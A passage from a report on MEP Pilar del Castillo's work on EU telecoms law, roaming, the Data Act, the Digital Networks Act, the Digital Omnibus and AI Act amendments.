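The charge of betrayal is only partly fair. Parliament lost its definition, and operators may treat categories of traffic differently if those categories have different technical needs, which goes further than del Castillo's speech suggested. But the requirement that optimisation of specialised services be "necessary" is much closer to the plenary's wording than to her own committee's. BEREC's 2016 guidelines gave 4G voice calls, live internet television and remote surgery as examples of services that could qualify.

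In rulings of 2020 and 2021, the EU's Court of Justice found that zero-rating tariffs break the duty to treat traffic equally. The text was therefore stronger than Reda had feared, though this became clear only years after it was adopted.

Del Castillo also said that Europe would be the only region in the world to guarantee net neutrality by law. Chile and Brazil already had such laws, so the claim holds only if "region" means a bloc of countries. The Socialist negotiator Patrizia Toia made a better comparison in the same debate, noting that the American rules came from a regulator and could change at any time. The regulator repealed them in 2017.

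### Roaming and the 18-month delay

The same regulation ended roaming surcharges, the extra amounts people paid to use their phones in another EU country. When a Spanish customer calls from Germany, the Spanish operator pays a German network a wholesale price. If the operator can no longer pass this on to the customer, a high price may force it to sell at a loss.

Del Castillo's report and the plenary both set 15 December 2015 as the end date for roaming charges, with a Commission review of wholesale prices six months earlier. The governments wanted more time, and the final date was 15 June 2017. From 30 April 2016, the surcharge could not exceed two cents for a text and five cents for either a minute of calling or a megabyte of data, according to NL Times' *Europe backs net neutrality, scraps mobile phone roaming charges* (2015). A fair-use clause stopped people from buying a cheap foreign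 contract and using it permanently at home.

Del Castillo called roaming charges a tax on free movement and a "digital customs" barrier. Roger Helmer of the UK Independence Party thought abolishing them would benefit business travellers, while customers who never went abroad would pay more at home. Ford replied that the review of wholesale prices would prevent this. The EU lowered the wholesale caps in 2017, before the surcharges ended, and in 2022 it extended the roaming rules to 2032.

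Parliament had also wanted spectrum licences to last at least 25 years, as her report proposed, to give mobile operators time to recover their investment. The governments refused to discuss spectrum. Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president in charge, promised to return to the issue in the next review of telecoms law.

### The Electronic Communications Code

*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), a Council of the EU note on the accompanying BEREC proposal, dates the review to 14 September 2016. The Electronic Communications Code merged four 2002 directives into one. Its main new aim was to encourage investment in fibre and 5G. Parliament approved the Code on 14 November 2018 by 584 votes to 42, with 50 abstentions.

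Under the Code, dominant operators normally have to open their networks to rivals on terms that the regulator sets. The co-investment rules let an operator planning a new fibre network instead invite competitors to share the cost and risk, through joint ownership or long-term purchase agreements. The offer must be fair and stay open throughout the network's lifetime. If at least one competitor joins and the regulator makes the commitments binding for at least seven years, the new fibre is generally exempt from further obligations.

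Suppose an operator replaces a town's copper lines with fibre. Rivals that invest get access to the fibre on the agreed terms, while those that stay out keep only the quality and reach they had before and may find it hard to compete once customers expect fibre speeds. Smaller operators feared this would help former monopolies regain their position. The regulator can still step in if serious competition problems remain, which limits that risk but also makes the exemption less certain for investors.

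The Commission now took up Parliament's earlier demand for spectrum licences of at least 25 years. Governments sell these licences at auction and did not want to commit for so long. Under the compromise, licences for wireless broadband last at least 15 years, with an extension where needed to give operators 20 years of predictable conditions. States also had to make important 5G frequencies available by the end of 2020.

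The package also capped the price of calls and texts from a customer's own country to another EU country, which the roaming rules did not cover. Since 15 May 2019 consumers have paid at most 19 cents a minute for calls and six cents per text, before VAT. Negotiators agreed the caps together with the Code, but the new BEREC Regulation added them to the open internet regulation.

In 2014 del Castillo's committee had rejected the Commission's plan to regulate these prices, arguing that the market for international calls was already competitive. But four years later Parliament pushed for caps, which the Commission had not proposed. The EU extended the caps in 2024.

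Because the Code is a directive, each member state had to write it into national law by 21 December 2020. The Commission opened proceedings against 24 of the 27 for missing the deadline. In April 2022 it took ten of them to court, including Spain, which passed its new telecoms law that June.

### The Digital Networks Act

On 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, a regulation that would apply directly and so avoid such delays. It would replace the Code, the BEREC Regulation and the core of the open internet rules, according to *Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act (DNA)* by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body representing employers, unions and other groups.

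Under the Digital Networks Act, BEREC would continue alongside a new Office for Digital Networks. The Commission would gain a veto over national plans for allocating spectrum. Agence Europe's *With Digital Networks Act, European Commission definitively abandons introduction of "network fees"* notes that governments are likely to resist this. The commissioner responsible is Henna Virkkunen, who as a member of Parliament praised del Castillo's negotiating in the 2015 debate.

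Telecoms operators had hoped that large platforms such as YouTube and Netflix would have to pay network fees for the traffic they generate. The Commission, which had already promised the United States not to introduce these fees, left them out and offered voluntary conciliation between the companies instead.

This time the file went to the centrist Renew group, which chose the Polish member Michał Kobosko as rapporteur in February (Tar, 2026, *EU Parliament roles assigned for Digital Networks Act, Cybersecurity Act*). His draft report creates a category of "significant traffic provider" for companies that account for at least 2 per cent of downstream internet traffic in the EU at peak hours, and makes dispute resolution mandatory. *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* (2026), an article from a technology industry lobby some of whose members would probably have to pay, calls this a return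 to network fees. The EESC, which has no such stake, also recommended ruling out mandatory payments based on traffic, in an opinion passed in June by 206 votes to 1.

By the end of October 2026, the draft was nearing the stage when committee members table amendments, which Del Castillo can do as a member of ITRE.

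## The Data Act and her record on artificial intelligence

The Data Act, for which del Castillo was Parliament's rapporteur, requires manufacturers that control the data from connected machines to share the data with the machines' users. The idea is similar to that of the telecoms laws, which can oblige an operator to let rivals use its network. The Commission proposed the regulation in February 2022, and most of it has applied since 12 September 2025.

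### How the law works for a farmer's tractor

A connected tractor records its position, fuel use and engine faults and sends this data to the manufacturer's server. The manufacturer does not legally own the data, but it controls them because it designed the tractor. Under the Data Act, the manufacturer is the "data holder", and the farmer who owns, rents or leases the tractor is the "user".

The farmer can demand any data that the manufacturer has or can easily obtain from the tractor. The manufacturer must provide the data free, in a machine-readable format and, where feasible, in real time. It must also include the metadata needed to use them, such as the units of a sensor reading. The right does not extend to what the manufacturer's software infers from the data, so the farmer can get the engine readings but not the company's forecast of the next breakdown. The manufacturer needs a contract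 with the farmer before it can use the tractor's non-personal data.

The farmer can also tell the manufacturer to send the data to someone else, such as an independent mechanic. The manufacturer may charge the mechanic a reasonable fee, but no more than its costs if the mechanic's firm is small or medium-sized. Neither the farmer nor the mechanic may use the data to develop a competing tractor. The largest online platforms, which the EU designates as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, cannot receive data in this way.

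Detailed engine data might reveal trade secrets to a rival, such as how the manufacturer tunes its engines. The manufacturer and the farmer must therefore first agree on how to keep such data confidential. If they cannot agree, or the farmer breaks the agreement, the manufacturer can withhold the data. It can refuse a request outright only in exceptional circumstances. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2026), the manufacturer must demonstrate, case by case, that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage despite every precaution, and it must notify the national authority.

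During a flood, a public authority could ask the manufacturer for tractor data that show which fields are under water. The manufacturer must supply them free of charge, though a small company may claim compensation. Outside emergencies, a public body can request only non-personal data. It must need the data for a specific task assigned to it by law, such as compiling official statistics, and must have tried other ways to get them. It then normally pays the company's costs and a reasonable margin.

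The rules on cloud switching protect cloud providers' customers, such as the software company that stores the farmer's records. If the company wants to leave, its provider can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. A provider that can show this is technically unfeasible may take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

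### Del Castillo's draft of September 2022

Del Castillo's draft report (European Parliament, 2022) contained 94 amendments. Her underlying principle was that users must be able to access and share the data their products generate. But she also wanted to avoid "new considerable additional costs and legal uncertainties for companies", and most of her larger changes served that aim.

Her draft narrowed the right of access to cover only data that the manufacturer could itself reach. It excluded prototypes, so that nobody could use the law to study a product still in testing, and devices designed mainly to display, play or record content. It also strengthened users' rights by adding metadata to the data they could request and barring manufacturers from using manipulative screen designs to discourage requests.

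Her most far-reaching proposal was to exempt all small and medium-sized manufacturers from having to share data with users. The Commission had exempted only micro and small companies. Del Castillo argued that design obligations risked overburdening smaller firms, which is plausible, since they have fewer engineers and lawyers. But under EU law a medium-sized company can have up to 249 employees. A farmer who bought even an expensive harvester from such a company would have had no right to the machine's data.

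She accepted that companies must comply with public bodies' requests for data, but thought the Commission's idea of "exceptional need" covered too many situations. She wanted companies to provide data free only to respond to an emergency. In every other case they would receive fair payment that at least covered their costs, whereas the Commission had capped payment at costs plus a reasonable margin. She also wanted governments to stop several authorities from asking the same company for the same data, and wanted public bodies to be liable for damage if they failed to protect the data they received.

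### The debate of March 2023

The committee approved her report in February 2023 by 59 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions (European Parliament, 2023). The plenary debated it on 14 March (European Parliament, *Duomenų aktas*, 2023). Del Castillo told members that European companies left 80 per cent of industrial data underused and that the law would add €270 billion to the EU's GDP by 2028. These figures, which came from the Commission, describe what wider data sharing might be worth, so they depend on how much data the law's exceptions leave to share.

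Damian Boeselager of the Greens praised del Castillo's cooperation and thought Parliament had improved the proposal, but he said the text gave companies "a million excuses" not to share data. He listed trade secrets, security settings, the ban on building competing products and the exclusion of data from complex algorithms, and warned that the law could become a "data suppression act". Elena Kountoura of the Left agreed that trade secrets needed protection but feared that companies would misuse this protection to deny users access.

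Other members spoke for consumers. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens gave the example of an electric car whose owner has to use the brand's own garage because other mechanics cannot access the car's computer. Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, wanted manufacturers to tell buyers how long a smart device would receive software updates, because companies often end the service before the device wears out.

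Del Castillo did not answer these objections in her closing speech, which thanked her colleagues and asked for a strong negotiating mandate. She had already addressed trade secrets in her draft, where she argued that a precise definition of the data, stronger remedies against misuse and the exclusion of prototypes would protect companies, and that a broader exception risked making the user's right meaningless. Her position was reasonable, but it was closer to Boeselager's than the text he was criticising was. Members had since strengthened the trade-secret provisions to stop competitors from reverse-engineering products, according to the European Parliament's *Data Act*.

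Marina Kaljurand, a Socialist, thought the section on public bodies would make companies share too much with governments, and Geert Bourgeois of the Conservatives wanted very strict limits. Commissioner Thierry Breton, by contrast, complained that Parliament had restricted requests to non-personal data, which he said would make it considerably harder for authorities to get help in a crisis. The EPP Group's *New rules a game changer for data economy* had defended the power to request data with an example from the pandemic, when anonymised location data from mobile networks helped researchers analyse the spread of the virus. That example supports access in emergencies but not Breton's case for personal data, since the location data were anonymous.

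Parliament adopted its position the same day by 500 votes to 23, with 110 abstentions.

### What she won and gave up

Trilogue began at the end of March 2023 and produced a deal in late June. The main changes from her draft were these:

| | Commission, February 2022 | Del Castillo's draft, September 2022 | Final regulation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the user can demand | Data generated by use of the product | Data accessible to the manufacturer, with metadata | "Readily available" data, with metadata |
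| Prototypes | No exclusion | Excluded | Excluded |
| Manufacturers free from the duty to share | Micro and small | Micro, small and medium-sized | Micro and small; medium-sized for a limited time |
| Companies free from public requests | Micro and small | Micro, small and medium-sized | Micro and small, but not in emergencies |
| Payment outside emergencies | At most costs plus a reasonable margin | At least costs plus a reasonable margin | Costs plus a reasonable margin |
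| Trade secrets | Confidentiality measures | Confidentiality measures taken in advance | Also a right to withhold data and, in exceptional cases, to refuse |

Del Castillo secured most of the definitions she wanted but few of the exemptions. Small companies ended up with more obligations towards public bodies than the Commission had proposed. The negotiators also dropped the exclusion of devices for displaying and playing content. They compromised between Parliament's position and Breton's on personal data, which authorities can request in an emergency if non-personal data are not enough, but not for other tasks.

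The right to refuse a request gave manufacturers more than she had proposed. In May 2023, during the talks, Siemens, SAP and other companies wrote to the Commission that the law would force them to hand over core know-how. They asked for a right to refuse and got a narrow version. Table.Media's *Data Act* (2023) reported in November that companies still feared for their trade secrets, although by then they bore the burden of proof only if they wanted to refuse outright. The right may cause practical problems for farmers, because a manufacturer can refuse first and leave the farmer to complain to an authority or go to court.

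On 19 July, 63 committee members voted for the deal (European Parliament roll-call record, 2023). The plenary approved it on 9 November by 481 votes to 31, with 71 abstentions (Table.Media, *Data Act receives clear approval in Parliament*, 2023).

### Cloud switching, from 2013 to the Data Act

Del Castillo had worked on cloud computing a decade earlier. Her 2013 own-initiative report responded to a Commission strategy that already discussed portability, the ability to move data from one provider to another. That December, Parliament adopted a resolution based on her report, calling for standards that would let customers move data and services easily. The aim therefore predated 2022, but the resolution was non-binding and relied on standards, whereas the Data Act gives customers a right against their provider.

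Del Castillo had less control over the Data Act's cloud chapter than over the rest, because the internal market committee had exclusive competence for it. The committee's rapporteur was Adam Bielan, a Polish Conservative. In her draft, del Castillo wrote that she had not focused on the chapter for that reason, though she still proposed three changes. One required simple and conspicuous contracts. The other two favoured providers by requiring them to remove only "significant" obstacles to switching and by dropping the six-month limit on difficult moves. She argued that six months might be unrealistic for a company moving a whole industrial platform. The final law extended the limit to seven months and covers obstacles in general, not only significant ones.

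In the March debate, Alexandra Geese of the Greens accused the internal market committee of wrecking the Commission's attempt to open a market dominated by two large companies. Maria da Graça Carvalho, who had negotiated the chapter for the EPP Group, had said earlier in the debate that it removed unjustified fees and made switching simpler. The ban on switching charges supports Carvalho's view, but rewriting software that depends on one provider's tools can still be expensive for a customer.

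### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, barely two months after the Data Act began to apply, the Commission proposed to amend it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, it would merge three other laws into the Data Act, including the Data Governance Act of 2022, which covers voluntary data sharing. It would also amend the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, an analysis by a law firm, describes three changes to the rules that del Castillo negotiated:

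- Public bodies could demand data almost exclusively in genuine emergencies. A statistics office could no longer normally use the Data Act to ask for tractor data.
- Manufacturers could also refuse a request if it risked exposing trade secrets to entities connected to countries outside the EU with insufficient legal protection.
- Smaller cloud providers, including companies slightly above the usual size limit for a medium-sized firm, would get relief from the switching rules for contracts signed before 12 September 2025.

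Del Castillo's 2022 positions only partly match this package. The relief for smaller cloud providers resembles the exemptions she wanted for smaller manufacturers. But she had proposed that public bodies pay for data outside emergencies, not lose access to it, and had warned against trade-secret rules that would defeat the user's right. She wrote all this before the law applied, so it is weak evidence of her current view of the Omnibus.

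The emergency limit would spare companies some paperwork and reduce the risk of unwanted government requests. EDRi (2026) objected to the limit and argued that the rules on public access already lacked clarity and a clear purpose.

The rapporteur in ITRE is Aura Salla, a Finnish member of del Castillo's group who used to lobby for Meta. Transparency International EU and other organisations sent a letter asking the committee's coordinators to withdraw her appointment, citing her work for Meta against EU digital rules (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*). Their concern applies more to the changes to the GDPR, which affect Meta's business directly, than to those on tractors. ITRE shares the file with the civil liberties committee, so Salla cannot write Parliament's position alone. The joint draft of June 2026 adds rules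 on companies that broker data sharing and more oversight provisions for the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

That month *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, named trade secrets and cloud switching as the two most important disputes for business. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and others wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Czechia replied, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU, that the draft would make the exemptions "widely applicable" and undermine the main principles of the Data Act. Some industry groups wanted to exclude trade secrets from the law altogether, because the Council's draft still required proof of economic harm case by case. The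 Czech objection seems stronger, because under a complete exclusion a manufacturer could call its engine data a trade secret and leave the farmer with little to demand.

Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027, and trilogue can begin only after that. Until then the Data Act of 2023 applies unchanged. Del Castillo can vote on the committee's text as a member of ITRE.

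### Artificial intelligence

Del Castillo did much less work on AI than on data. From 2020 to 2022 she sat on Parliament's special committee on AI, which held hearings and drafted a non-binding report but had no power over legislation. The internal market and civil liberties committees then led Parliament's work on the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk, and ITRE contributed an opinion.

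She signed seven amendments for that opinion in March 2022. Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022) gives their text. One would have had high-risk systems meet the law's requirements "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art and industry standards". Another made the relevant requirements depend on the type of risk a system posed. A third narrowed the duty to check training data for bias.

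These amendments would have given developers more flexibility. The argument for referring to the state of the art is that a law cannot sensibly require what nobody yet knows how to build. But a reference to industry standards could also let companies weaken the requirement by agreeing on lax standards. The final AI Act mentions the state of the art, which the Council also wanted, but does not mention industry standards in that provision.

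In March 2025 Parltrack credited del Castillo with 7 amendments to the AI Act, 95 to the Data Act and 138 to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Members co-sign many amendments, and the totals do not measure influence. Nearly all of her Data Act amendments probably come from her draft report. Tsvetelina Penkova, a Socialist who was not the rapporteur, has 294 amendments to the Data Act, according to Parltrack's *294 Amendments of Tsvetelina PENKOVA related to 2022/0047(COD)* (2022).

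In the Data Act debate, del Castillo treated AI mainly as an industry that needs data. She said the development of AI, the cloud and quantum computing was "inextricably linked to the availability of data", and she counted the AI Act among the laws that would strengthen Europe's "strategic sovereignty". Both remarks fit her wider argument about competitiveness. She did not discuss catastrophic risk or loss of human control over AI in either remark, so they do not show her position on those issues.

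The EPP Group supported the AI Act when Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The group's position does not establish her own views on the Act or on the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends it. Parliament approved those amendments in June 2026, together with a ban on "nudifier" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendments, which postpone some of the Act's deadlines, took effect in July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The Council's October position on the rest of the package would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on that ground, though lawyers dispute whether the GDPR allows it.
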